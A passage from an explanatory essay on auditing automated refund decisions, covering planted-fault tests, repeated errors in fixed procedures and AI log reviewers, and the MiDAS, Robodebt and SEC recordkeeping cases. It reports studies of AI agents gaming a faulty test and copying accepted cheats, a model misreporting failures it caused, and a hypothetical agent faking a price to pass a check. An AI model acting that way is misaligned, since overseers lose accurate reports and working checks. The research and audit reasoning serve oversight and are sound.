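Records of what the approver opened are somewhat better evidence, and they can also disprove a reason such as "damage confirmed". But an approver can open a photograph without noticing what it contains. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) put a picture of a gorilla into lung scans and asked 24 radiologists to look for signs of cancer. Twenty didn't report the gorilla, and eye tracking showed that most of them had looked straight at it.

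Planted faults test what an approver does with an improper request, which is where the two imaginary teams differed. Anthropic's experiment used them, and so do airports when they project images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. The retailer could reuse the invented requests that test approvers' reasons and make some of them break the policy, for example by including a photograph of a different product. It should keep some proper requests in the mix, because otherwise an approver who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

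An approver who handles 4,000 cases a month could receive 40 with planted faults, or 1% of the cases. If the approver catches 12, the estimated catch rate is 30%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. That is precise enough to tell a careful approver from a careless one, but not to rank two careful ones.

Planting more faults would narrow the margin, but it would also change what the retailer is measuring. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search images of cluttered objects for tools. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. An approver who meets a planted fault every few minutes will therefore be more alert than one who meets a real fault once a week. For the same reason, a test at 1% probably overstates the share of faults that approvers catch if real faults are rarer than that.

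The difficulty of the planted faults also matters. A 90% catch rate on photographs of the wrong product is weak evidence that refunds for damage the customer caused would be caught as often. The retailer could base its planted cases on past mistakes that customers or suppliers reported, but this would leave out any kind of mistake that nobody has noticed.

Staff should know that such tests take place, but not when. Secret tests can look like a trap, and announcing that they happen gives the log some of the deterrent effect its defenders claim.

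The retailer can test its auditors in a similar way, by putting through a $180 test refund without approval. If nobody reports it within a month, either nobody read that part of the log or the reader didn't recognise the fault. If someone reports it but the next such refund also goes through, the retailer failed to correct the fault. The retailer should list its test refunds in advance and give the list to someone outside the refund team. Otherwise an employee could later pass off a real improper payment as a test.

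## How fixed review procedures repeat one error across many cases

A fixed review procedure is a checklist, rule or automated judge that an organisation applies unchanged to every case. When the procedure is wrong, it tends to repeat the same mistake in every case of a kind, whereas people working separately make more scattered mistakes. Even attentive reviewers can miss a fault if they all follow the same checklist and it doesn't cover that fault.

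One of the retailer's rules is that no refund may exceed the price paid. Suppose the software enforcing this rule reads the price from the field for card payments. That field contains zero if the customer paid by gift card, so the software refuses the refund. Gift cards account for 1% of refund requests, so the software wrongly refuses 100 requests a day. Each log entry shows a price of $0, a request for, say, $64, and a refusal. An auditor who compares these entries with the rule will conclude that the workflow followed it every time.

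### Why automation makes mistakes repeat

People who misread 1% of requests at random would also make 100 mistakes a day, but those mistakes would be easier to find. If a second person checked the same request independently, the chance that both misread it would be one in 10,000. A wrongly refused customer who asked again would have a 99% chance of a correct answer. The faulty software gives the same answer every time, so using it to check a request again repeats the mistake. Retries inside a workflow can have the same problem. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which agents that simply tried again repeated their underlying errors.

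The number of common errors also depends on the mix of cases. Random mistakes would stay near 100 a day all year, but if gift cards rose to 10% of refund requests after Christmas, the software would wrongly refuse 1,000 customers a day even though nobody had changed it.

Human mistakes aren't fully independent either. A misleading line in the staff manual could make all five approvers refuse the same customers. But unlike the software, a person who has turned away ten gift card customers in a row may start to wonder why.

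### The chance of catching a fault in a sample

An auditor who samples the log will catch the gift card fault only if the sample contains an affected case and the auditor recognises that it is wrong. The chance of this happening at least once is:

P(detect) = 1 − (1 − pd)^n

If a fault affects a share p of cases, and the review procedure recognises it in an affected case with probability d, then reviewing one randomly drawn case exposes the fault with probability pd. The chance that the review does not expose it in any of n randomly drawn cases is (1 − pd)^n.

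For the gift cards, p is 0.01, so a daily sample of 50 has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39.5% chance of containing at least one affected case. If the auditor always recognises the fault, the chance of detecting it is also 39.5% on any one day, and 97% over a week of daily samples.

| Chance of recognising the fault (d) | Sample of 50 | Sample of 500 | All 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 39.5% | 99.3% | 100% |
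| 10% | 4.9% | 39.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The bottom row applies if the checklist has no question about how the customer paid and reviewers do only what the checklist requires. The retailer could then review every request for a year without finding the fault.

The formula assumes that each review has an independent chance of catching the fault, which is roughly true when reviewers miss faults because they are tired. It overstates the chance of detection when every review uses the same checklist and d is a guess about what that checklist covers. Say a manager thinks there is a 50% chance that the checklist covers payment methods. Entering d = 0.5 gives a 99.3% chance of detection in a sample of 1,000. But if the checklist doesn't cover payment methods, all 1,000 reviews will miss the fault. The real chance of detection is therefore about 50%, and a larger sample can't raise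 it.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

The same error affected many people claiming unemployment benefits in Michigan. From 2013 the state's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS, which Bridge Michigan says was designed to find fraud and operate without human oversight. In December 2016 the state published a review of fraud cases. The Associated Press (2017) reported that 93% of the computer system's determinations in those cases were wrong.

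Claimants who later sued said one cause was that the software spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly over 13 weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first six weeks and then lost the job would appear to have earned $500 every week, including the weeks for which they correctly reported no income. The software treated the difference as a sign of fraud, and would have done so for anyone with a similar work history.

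With an error rate of 93%, a reviewer who opened three random determinations and could recognise a wrong one would have had a 99.97% chance of finding at least one. For about two years, the state failed either to check whether the determinations were correct or to act on what it found.

Michigan Public (2016) quoted Congressman Sander Levin, who wanted the state to re-examine all the automated decisions. By May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency was working through about 28,000 fraud cases from 2013 to 2015. It had reversed 47.5% of those it reviewed that year, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The 93% figure therefore doesn't describe every fraud finding from those years, though 47.5% is still a terrible rate for accusations of fraud. Bridge Michigan reports that the system flagged 40,000 people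 with valid claims and that the state paid $20 million in 2022 to settle a class action.

MiDAS also erred in the other direction. A later state audit found that the agency had set penalties for real fraud too low about half the time and had programmed the software incorrectly, Michigan Capitol Confidential reports. The auditors estimated that the agency may have missed $840 million in penalties.

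### How well AI models find faults in logs

A retailer that can't read 10,000 runs a day might give the job to an AI model. Researchers test such reviewers on logs in which people have already marked the fault. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built Who&When, a collection of logs of failed runs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. They had models read the whole log at once, go through it step by step, or repeatedly decide which half contained the fault. The best method named the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the responsible step in 14.2%.

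Results have improved since then. The tool in *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) identified the agent at fault in 72.3% of cases and the faulty step in 52.7%. It maps which steps used the results of earlier ones and follows a suspected error through that map. In one run, an agent fetched a film ranking at step 12, another agent overlooked a film in it at step 16, and the system answered five films instead of six at step 19. The tool correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error. When Deng and colleagues reran the three original methods with newer models, those methods found the faulty step in 14.7% to 37.5% of cases, so better models probably explain only part of the improvement.

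The same tool found 80.3% of the faulty steps in text logs from Who&When Pro, a newer collection in which researchers inserted the errors. Inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, since even a model that just read the whole log found about 70% of them. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports that the best method on another set of tests located the critical error in 34% of cases on average.

Another common test, *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), has 148 traces in which people marked 841 errors. The strictest score requires a reviewer to give both the location and the type of an error (*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, 2026). The best model in the original tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

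A reviewer's score means little without a comparison to a simpler method. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) compared GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with a simple program that looked for error messages, repetition and drift from the task. On the hand-built part of the Who&When collection, each found 17.2% of the faulty steps. On the rest, GPT-4o found 30.2% and the program 12.7%. Current models would probably do better than GPT-4o.

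Specialised training helps automated reviewers, but the benefit may not carry over to other software. *RecordRoute* (2026) describes a reviewer that found 82% of faulty steps on kinds of task it had not trained on. On logs from unfamiliar agent software it found 49.0%, slightly less than the 49.4% it would have found by always blaming the last step. If the retailer replaced its agent software, a reviewer that had worked well could become nearly useless, even though the reviewer itself had not changed.

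*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that a long run typically goes wrong at one step and that the error affects every later step, so finding the exact step matters. Who&When contains only failed runs, but the retailer's reviewer would first have to work out which of 10,000 runs had failed, and would raise false alarms in the process.

An overall score also doesn't show whether a reviewer's misses are random or always involve the same types of fault. A reviewer that catches a random half of all faults would find the gift card problem on the first day, because it would have 100 chances. One that always misses the same half of the fault types could have the same score, but might never find the problem.

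### Models that make the same mistakes

Adding a second model as a check helps less than it seems to, because models often share errors. Two reviewers that each miss 20% of faults will both miss only 4% if their errors are independent, but 20% if they miss the same faults.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. A retailer that buys the two best models from two suppliers may therefore find that they share more mistakes than it expects.

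Several models are less able to outvote each other's mistakes when they make the same ones. Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since a tempting wrong answer attracts people as well as models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, so the vote missed an available correct answer on about 14% of all questions.

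Shared errors also distort scores when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a judge model overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. They recommend checking each judge against known correct answers, separately for each model it grades.

Models may also favour their own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models in which the more capable ones were no less biased towards their own work.

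A model can also misread a fault it has caused. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment at the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-6 Astra gave other models too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. GPT-6 Astra then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. In later tests on tasks from Epoch AI's staff jobs, none of six recent models met the standard the group sets for employees, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

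AI reviewers can still be very good. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Harvard working paper in which an AI judge and former journal editors both usually preferred AI-written reviews of unpublished papers to reviews by well-paid experts. A model's bias towards AI writing might explain the AI judge's choices, but not the editors'. A reviewer can outperform experts on average and still miss the same kind of problem in every case.

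### One accepted cheat and its imitators

Agents can also copy a mistake that a review procedure has let through. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one wrong test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to stop and report a task they couldn't complete. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests.

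In Vaid's experiments, 7% of agents cheated when working alone, 4% when they could see only honest work, and 94% when they could see a teammate's accepted cheat. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round, but about four fifths of the agents used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

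The acceptance rule was part of the cause. When Vaid merely told lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. In a comparison group of team agents who had an empty record and were not told this, 4 of 68 cheated.

Correcting the label afterwards helped only partly. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated, because the record had shown them a method that worked. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no label, compared with 82% if the cheat was already labelled accepted.

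These rates may not apply to refunds, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't, but a fresh agent working from their notes was only slightly more likely to cheat than usual.

The retailer should still be careful about letting agents use past refunds as precedents. Suppose an agent gets a gift card refund past the price check by entering a false price, and the log marks the refund "paid". Other agents that find the entry may copy it, and 100 wrong refusals a day could become 100 false records. Vaid recommends running hidden tests before accepting anything. For refunds, such a test could compare the entered price with the original receipt before other agents can see the entry.

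### The case for fixed procedures

A fixed procedure treats similar cases the same way. Two customers with the same cracked kettle get the same answer, no matter which approver is on duty or how tired that person is. Fixed procedures also make results comparable. If the refusal rate rises from 10% to 15% while the procedure stays the same, the retailer knows the requests have changed. If five approvers were using their own judgement, the cause might be a new approver.

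A simple checklist can also help skilled people remember steps they would otherwise skip. Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a surgical checklist in eight hospitals around the world, and deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. But their study had no control group, and Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no significant fall in deaths when 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted checklists. The benefit probably depends on how staff use the list.

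A repeated error is also easier to correct once someone has found it. If the gift card fault lasted 90 days, the retailer could search the log for gift card orders to list all 9,000 wrongly treated customers, then change one line of code to fix the fault. This search only works if the log records how each customer paid. To find 9,000 scattered human mistakes, the retailer would have to recheck all 900,000 requests.

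Affected cases may still need individual review after they are found. Michigan could list everyone it had accused of fraud through the software, but in mid-2017 it was still reviewing cases from 2013 because someone had to decide who had actually committed fraud. By then many people had paid money back.

These advantages are large enough that the retailer should keep its fixed procedures, but it also needs checks that can find the mistakes those procedures repeat.

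### Finding common errors sooner

Stratified sampling divides the cases into groups and draws some from each. If the retailer takes ten of its 50 daily cases from gift card orders, the sample will include affected ones. A reviewer who recognises the fault only 30% of the time would have a 97% chance of catching it that day, compared with 14% if the 50 cases were drawn from all requests.

Choosing the groups is difficult. Five payment methods, four reasons for return and three sales channels already make 60 combinations, more than the daily sample can cover. The retailer could start with the fields its rules use and anything new, such as a payment method added last month.

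Stratification doesn't help if the reviewers never consider how the customer paid, so the questions need to vary too. The retailer could keep a core list for comparability and add two questions a day from a list of 20, so each would come up every ten days. If one question is whether the recorded price matches the receipt, reviewers would find the fault through the ten gift card cases within ten days, after at most 1,000 wrong refusals. With a random sample of 50, finding it would take about 25 days on average. Reviewers should also be able to report anything that seems odd, because nobody can list every question in advance.

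Reviewers need different information as well as different questions. Any model that reads only the log entry will see a price of $0 and agree with the refusal, whichever company built the model. A reviewer with the customer's receipt can see that she paid $64. For this fault, giving an ordinary clerk the receipt would help more than giving a better model the log entry.

Customers already have that information, so their complaints are useful. Suppose 5% of refused customers complain and the workflow normally refuses 10% of requests. The retailer would get about 50 complaints a day from other customers and five from gift card customers. Affected cases would make up 9% of complaints but 1% of all requests, so a review of 50 complaints would have about a 99% chance of including one. A complaints team that handles each case separately might still refund all five customers every day without reporting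 the pattern. The retailer should therefore count successful complaints by payment method, product and software version.

Complaints can't reveal errors that benefit the customer, just as nobody in Michigan had a reason to appeal a penalty that was too low. The retailer also has to sample approved refunds to find these errors.

A threshold can limit the damage by halting automatic decisions when a measure such as the error rate goes out of range. For example, if people review a sample of fraud findings each month, an agency could suspend automatic findings whenever more than 10% of the sample are wrong. A system with MiDAS's error rate would exceed that limit in its first month.

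The retailer's workflow would normally refuse about ten of the 100 daily gift card requests. A limit of 25 refusals would almost never trigger by chance, but if a software update introduced the fault, the workflow would reach the limit in about six hours. If the fault had been there since launch, the retailer would have no normal refusal rate for gift cards and would have to compare them with card payments instead.

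During the halt, the retailer could send only gift card requests to its five approvers and let other refunds continue. The approvers' workload would rise from 1,000 to 1,100 cases a day, cutting their time per case from 144 seconds to 131.

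## Decisions taken outside the automated record

A supervisor might phone the retailer's five approvers while they are receiving gift card requests and tell them to pay anyone who can show a receipt. The log would record the name and time for each approval, but not the call. The supervisor's instruction is an off-record decision, meaning one that affects the workflow's outcomes but is made outside what the log covers. A better recorder wouldn't have caught it, because the instruction wasn't given through software.

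### How decisions stay out of the log

People make some off-record decisions when they set up the workflow, before any request arrives. They pick the $100 threshold, write the model's instructions and choose which requests enter the workflow. Suppose the retailer's website sends 10,000 requests a day to the workflow and another 500, all disputed, to a telephone team. If the workflow refuses 1,000 requests, or 10%, and the telephone team refuses 300, the retailer refuses 1,300 of 10,500, or 12.4%. Every entry in the log is correct, but a manager who quotes 10% as the company's refusal rate is wrong because the log leaves out the telephone team's requests.

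Other decisions are exceptions for a single customer, which staff settle by phone or message and then enter as if nothing unusual had happened.

Staff may also use AI tools that their employer hasn't approved. An approver could paste a customer's letter into a chatbot on a personal phone, ask whether it sounds honest, and refuse the refund based on the answer. The log would record the refusal as the approver's decision. The retailer relies on the approver to check a model, but the approver would be relying on a second model without the retailer's knowledge, and that model may well make the same mistakes as the first.

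Choices not to act are the hardest to capture because a log records events. If a supervisor hears in November that gift card customers keep complaining about refusals and decides to look into it after Christmas, no program runs, so nothing is logged. At 100 wrong refusals a day, a 30-day wait affects 3,000 customers.

These gaps bias the log because contested cases are the most likely to be handled outside the system. A claim for a cracked kettle with a clear photograph needs no discussion. But an approver who thinks the model is wrong, or who wants to help a customer the policy excludes, has to ask someone outside the system because the approval screen has no place for the question. Some people also prefer not to record decisions they may have to defend.

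### A day with 80 missing overrides

The approvers receive 1,000 large requests a day, each with the model's proposal to pay or refuse. An override is a decision against that proposal. The log for one day shows 20 overrides, a rate of 2%.

Suppose there were 80 more. The Override button opens a long form, so in these cases the approver messaged the supervisor instead. The supervisor agreed that the model was wrong and resubmitted the request with a note to treat the customer as eligible. The model then proposed payment, and the approver clicked Approve. Counting each request once, by its final decision, the log holds 80 ordinary approvals that were really overrides:

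(20 + 80) / 1,000 = 10%

The true override rate is five times the logged one, even though the log is wrong about only 8% of the cases, because all 80 of those cases were overrides. If 80 cases had been lost at random instead, about eight would have been overrides, and the log would have shown 92 overrides in 920 cases, which is still 10%.

A manager might use the 2% figure to decide how much review the model needs. Say 600 of the 1,000 requests are for $250 or less, and the manager wants the model to decide those without review. If overrides are spread evenly across request amounts, approvers would have changed 12 of these decisions a day at the logged rate, but 60 at the true rate.

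The log can also make the approver who records overrides most conscientiously look like the problem. Suppose five approvers each handle 200 requests and override the model on 20. Approver 3 fills in the override form for 16 of them, while the other four fill it in once each. The log then shows approver 3 disagreeing with the model 16 times as often as any other approver.

Trends are unreliable for the same reason. If the retailer shortens the form and staff start recording 60 of the 100 overrides, the logged rate triples to 6% and the model appears to have got worse.

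### Messages at financial firms

American brokerage firms must keep their business communications so that regulators can inspect them. In December 2021, J.P. Morgan Securities admitted that its staff had often discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email from at least January 2018 to November 2020. The firm kept none of those messages. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's release *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021), staff across the firm did this openly within the firm, including the senior supervisors who were supposed to enforce its policy.

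When SEC staff asked for documents in other investigations, the firm often did not search its employees' phones. It acknowledged that this had deprived investigators of evidence for long periods, "in some instances permanently", and received a $125 million penalty.

The SEC (2022) then charged 16 more firms, which agreed to pay over $1.1 billion. To find out how widespread off-channel messaging was, the firms collected messages from the personal devices of a sample of their bankers and traders. The firms had not kept the large majority of their off-channel messages, and the SEC concluded that this had probably deprived it of evidence in various investigations.

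The SEC's attitude has since changed. Two of its commissioners dissented from one of these cases in September 2024, arguing that firms had no achievable way to comply. In January 2025 the SEC settled with 12 more firms for a combined $63 million, in what White & Case thought might be the last round of its kind (*SEC Announces Possible Last Wave of Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Actions*, 2025). Cook and Ruppert, executives at FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, report in *SEC Off-Channel Communications Settlements* that the terms were much less burdensome than before. They also report that firms that had settled earlier asked for their terms to be changed to match, and the SEC refused.

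By April 2026, the SEC, under new leadership, was criticising the whole campaign. In a statement reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), it counted 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since fiscal year 2022. It said the cases identified no direct harm to investors and called them a misallocation of resources.

The SEC now plans to loosen the rules. Brokers must keep communications about their "business as such". Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* (2026) notes that the SEC has never defined this phrase, which has been in the rule since 1961. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported that proposals to clarify or remove it were on the agenda for October. The industry had asked for changes. *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules*, from SIFMA, the main securities trade association,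 argues that the settlements showed how hard the existing requirements are to meet. Some enforcement continues. The disciplinary cases that FINRA (2026) published in April include one against a firm that failed to review and keep hundreds of business messages sent on unapproved platforms.

The SEC's two positions can both be true. The cases may have identified no harm to investors, and investigators may still have lost evidence, because nobody can establish what a permanently lost message contained. The absence of proven harm is therefore weak evidence that the gaps didn't matter, though the cases don't show that they did matter, either. The cases establish that for years a great deal of business talk at large, heavily regulated firms took place outside the official record. They don't show how much of it involved decisions rather than routine arrangements.

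### Robodebt and the draft legal advice

In Australia, a later inquiry traced decisions that had stayed out of the record. Robodebt was a 2015 government scheme to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the software took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Like the averaging that claimants alleged in Michigan, this made people with uneven earnings look as if they had under-reported. Anyone who couldn't disprove the discrepancy got a demand for repayment.

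Even a complete, unaltered and correct log of those calculations would not have shown that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. The proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the warning nor averaging.

The warning came up again in 2018, when a tribunal found that the law did not authorise this use of averaging. The Department of Social Services asked the law firm Clayton Utz for advice, and the draft was unfavourable. According to *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023), the department never had the draft finalised, and its most senior official said she first learned of it in November 2019. The department paid the bill, but the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme found no record of how the department had decided to pay without getting a final version.

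A departmental lawyer told the commission that this was normal because outside advice always arrived in draft for review. InDaily Queensland's *If legal advice isn't what the government wants to hear* (2022) reports other evidence that the firm had offered to "rework subtly" its advice, though with little room to do so. So perhaps no one ever decided to bury the advice, but leaving it in draft had the same effect.

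The Royal Commission concluded that if the department had shared the draft in August 2018, the agency running Robodebt should have gone to the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, sooner. The agency asked for advice in August 2019. A month later, the Solicitor-General advised that the government had no proper legal basis for demanding money solely because of averaging.

Some of this was deliberate. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and cleared four other people. One official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for ministers. The other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017. The Ombudsman had received the 2014 advice, but it came with a newer, favourable advice and an explanation that the older one concerned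 a different proposal. The Royal Commission found that explanation to be false.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that, within three months of receiving draft advice, an agency should either have it finalised or document its decision not to, with reasons. A choice not to act then leaves a record. The commission also wanted agencies to record any group they meant to exclude from a compliance process in clear documentation and, where technically possible, in the software's specification. The retailer could do the same for the disputed requests it sends to the telephone team.

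### Health records and observed work

Hospitals are one of the few places where researchers have compared computer logs with the work they are supposed to describe. Electronic health record systems automatically log what staff open and enter, and an observer can record what staff do. *Using electronic health record audit logs to study clinical activity* (Rule, Chiang and Hribar, 2020) reviewed 85 studies that relied on such logs. Nineteen validated their results, and only nine did so by direct observation. Accuracy varied with what the researchers were trying to measure.

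In a barcode medication system, a nurse is supposed to scan the patient's wristband and the medicine at the bedside so that the software can check one against the other. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel et al., 2008) identified 15 kinds of workaround. Some staff had stuck copies of patients' barcodes on carts or doorframes, or carried them on their belts. Scanning a copy gives the computer the same number as scanning the wristband, so an auditor reading the log would think the nurse had been with the patient.

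Nurses also overrode the system's alerts for 10.3% of the medicines they charted. An auditor could count those overrides because the software recorded them, but could not count the scans of copied barcodes.

The causes were mostly practical: smudged labels, chewed or missing wristbands, failing batteries, and poor wireless coverage. Similarly, the long form may explain most of the retailer's 80 unrecorded overrides, so they were not necessarily attempts to hide something.

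Records that people write by hand can also list work that was not done. Berdahl and colleagues (2019) shadowed nine trainee emergency doctors through 180 patient visits and compared the doctors' notes with what observers saw. For the physical examination, the observers could confirm only 53% of the body systems that the notes listed as examined. The observers may have missed some examinations, and nine trainees are a small group. Still, asking people to write more down will not by itself make the record more accurate.

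### Unapproved AI tools

Most figures on unapproved AI use come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Microsoft, for example, sells workplace AI tools as an alternative to consumer ones. In October 2025 it published a survey of about 2,000 British employees, conducted by the polling firm Censuswide. Of those surveyed, 71% said they had used consumer AI tools at work without their employer's approval, and 51% said they still did so every week.

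A larger study, also from 2025, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. It was conducted by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, a consulting firm that sells advice on managing AI. Of the employees who used AI, 57% said they had hidden their use of it and presented the output as their own work.

These commercial interests are a reason not to rely on the exact percentages, though they don't make the numbers false. The surveys also group employees who use a chatbot to tidy up an email with those who let it decide a case. Only the second use matters for an audit log, and neither headline figure counts it separately. The retailer can reasonably assume that some of its approvers use such tools, but not that half of its decisions come from those tools.

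Blocking chatbots on company computers would do little to stop approvers from using them on their own phones. It might be better to put an approved assistant in the approval screen, where the log can link each question and answer to the run. In Microsoft's survey, 28% of those who used unapproved tools said their employer offered no approved one, and this would give at least those people an alternative.

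### Whether to capture every conversation

If people make the most important decisions outside the log, one answer is to extend the log to wherever they make them. The retailer could record its phone lines, archive the team chat and ban business talk on personal devices. The argument for this is strong in finance. When the SEC announced the JPMorgan case, then-chair Gary Gensler pointed to the 2013 foreign exchange scandal, in which traders had committed violations over unofficial channels. Nobody can tell beforehand which conversation an investigator will need, and people doing something wrong won't volunteer a note about it.

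The objection is that people who know they are on the record will have their candid discussions elsewhere. JPMorgan's experience fits this, since even supervisors used unofficial channels despite a legal duty and a company policy. But it doesn't prove the objection, because the SEC's account doesn't explain why staff used their own phones. They may have been texting clients who preferred texts, rather than avoiding a regulator.

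Suppose the retailer starts archiving the team chat in which staff agreed the 80 overrides. The archive will hold all 80 if nobody changes their habits, but only 20 if approvers move the other 60 conversations to their own phones. In that case, the log and archive together would account for 40 of the 100 overrides, twice as many as before. But the manager now believes the company records every conversation, and is more likely to take 4% as the true rate than to wonder what is missing.

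Blanket capture can also make decisions worse in a way that no log would show. An approver who doesn't want to look unsure in an archived chat may stop asking for a second opinion. This risk and the loss of privacy make blanket capture a poor choice for a refund department, although a trading floor may need it. The retailer needs to know what its staff decided and why, and it can usually learn that without keeping the conversation.

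### A short record for each outside decision

The alternative is a decision record, a brief entry that a person writes and the software links to the run. For a $310 refund on a dishwasher, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Pay $310, against the model's proposal to refuse |
| Decided by | The supervisor, after a call from approver 3 |
| Time of decision | 13:50 |
| Reason | A repair shop's report, which the model could not open, confirms the fault |
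| Applies to | This run only |
| Time of entry | 16:30, marked late |

The form has to be short or approvers will avoid it. If five approvers share the day's 100 overrides equally and each override takes one minute to record, each approver spends 20 minutes a day on the form, about 4% of an eight-hour shift. At five minutes per override, that would rise to 100 minutes, or 21%, and the approvers would go back to messaging the supervisor.

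The log also needs an entry type for decisions made outside the automated record. Neither of the shared formats that the retailer could build on has an entry type even for routine human approval. If the only available label is "approved", staff can't show that a decision was made by phone, and auditors can't distinguish these exceptions from ordinary cases. A separate type would let auditors count them.

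Late entries are useful as long as everyone can see that they are late. The person supplies the time of the decision, and the software adds the time of entry, which the person can't edit. A note written two hours after a phone call deserves more trust than one written three weeks later, on the day the customer's lawyer got in touch. If the retailer punishes lateness, staff will leave the entry out or give a false time for the decision. It would do better to accept entries made within a day of the decision without comment and question only later ones.

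Software can record many of the set-up choices without relying on anyone's memory. The scheme by Ojewale and colleagues logs changes to prompts, settings and which users a system serves. They suggest that stricter environments could require a recorded approval before any deployment. The retailer could extend this by having the harness take a fingerprint of the threshold, the instructions and the routing rules at the start of each run. If the fingerprint changes and the log has no matching approval, the harness raises an alert. This would catch a threshold that somebody raised to $250 without approval, but it would not reveal why they did it. It also covers only settings that the harness can read. The website's rule for sending disputed requests to the telephone team probably belongs to a different department, which would have to agree to log its changes too.

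The retailer can apply the Royal Commission's deadline to choices not to act. When complaints about one payment method pass a set level, the software opens an entry, and within 14 days somebody has to record what they did or why they did nothing. The supervisor could still leave the gift card problem until January, but would have to record that decision under their own name after at most 1,400 wrong refusals.

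None of this works against a person determined to deceive, because they can type a false reason as quickly as a true one.

### Checking the log against interviews and outcomes

The retailer still has to find out how many outside decisions go unrecorded, and it can't learn this from the log alone. In the invented case of a bank's mortgage assistant, Ojewale and colleagues expect investigators to interview staff even when the audit trail is good.

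Suppose that on the day with 80 missing overrides, an interviewer picks 100 of the 980 cases logged as ordinary and asks the approver of each one whether they discussed it with anybody, used any other tool, or at first disagreed with the model. If people answer truthfully, about eight of the 100 will turn out to be overrides. That rate implies about 78 hidden overrides among the 980 cases, and adding the 20 in the log gives an override rate of 9.8%. The margin of error is wide, since the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 15%, but even 5% is more than double the logged rate. Sampling 400 cases over a month would halve the margin.

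Approvers won't always answer truthfully. If they admit to only half of the hidden overrides, the estimate falls to about 6%, which is too low but still closer to the truth than 2%. They will probably admit to more if the interviewer comes from outside the refund team and their answers can't get them disciplined. The interviews should also take place within a day or two, while the approvers still remember the cases.

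Outcomes provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. All 80 hidden overrides left a trace, because the supervisor had to resubmit each request with a changed note. An auditor could find them in minutes by searching for resubmitted requests, but would first have to know that staff used resubmission this way. The easiest way to learn that is to ask the staff. The auditor could also compare override counts across approvers. If the software assigns cases at random, differences between cases can't plausibly explain why approver 3 has 16 overrides and the others have one each, so the auditor should talk to the other four first.

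## Who keeps the log, who may read it and who answers

Even if the auditor has talked to all five approvers and established that a particular refund was wrong, nobody is accountable for it yet. The approval field provides the identifiable party that Ojewale and colleagues require, but it gives nobody the right to question approver 3 or the manager, or to impose consequences on either.

At a small company, one manager might set the refund threshold, hire the auditor and decide what to do about the auditor's findings. Even if the log were flawless, that manager would not be accountable to anyone.

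### One wrong refund and seven parties

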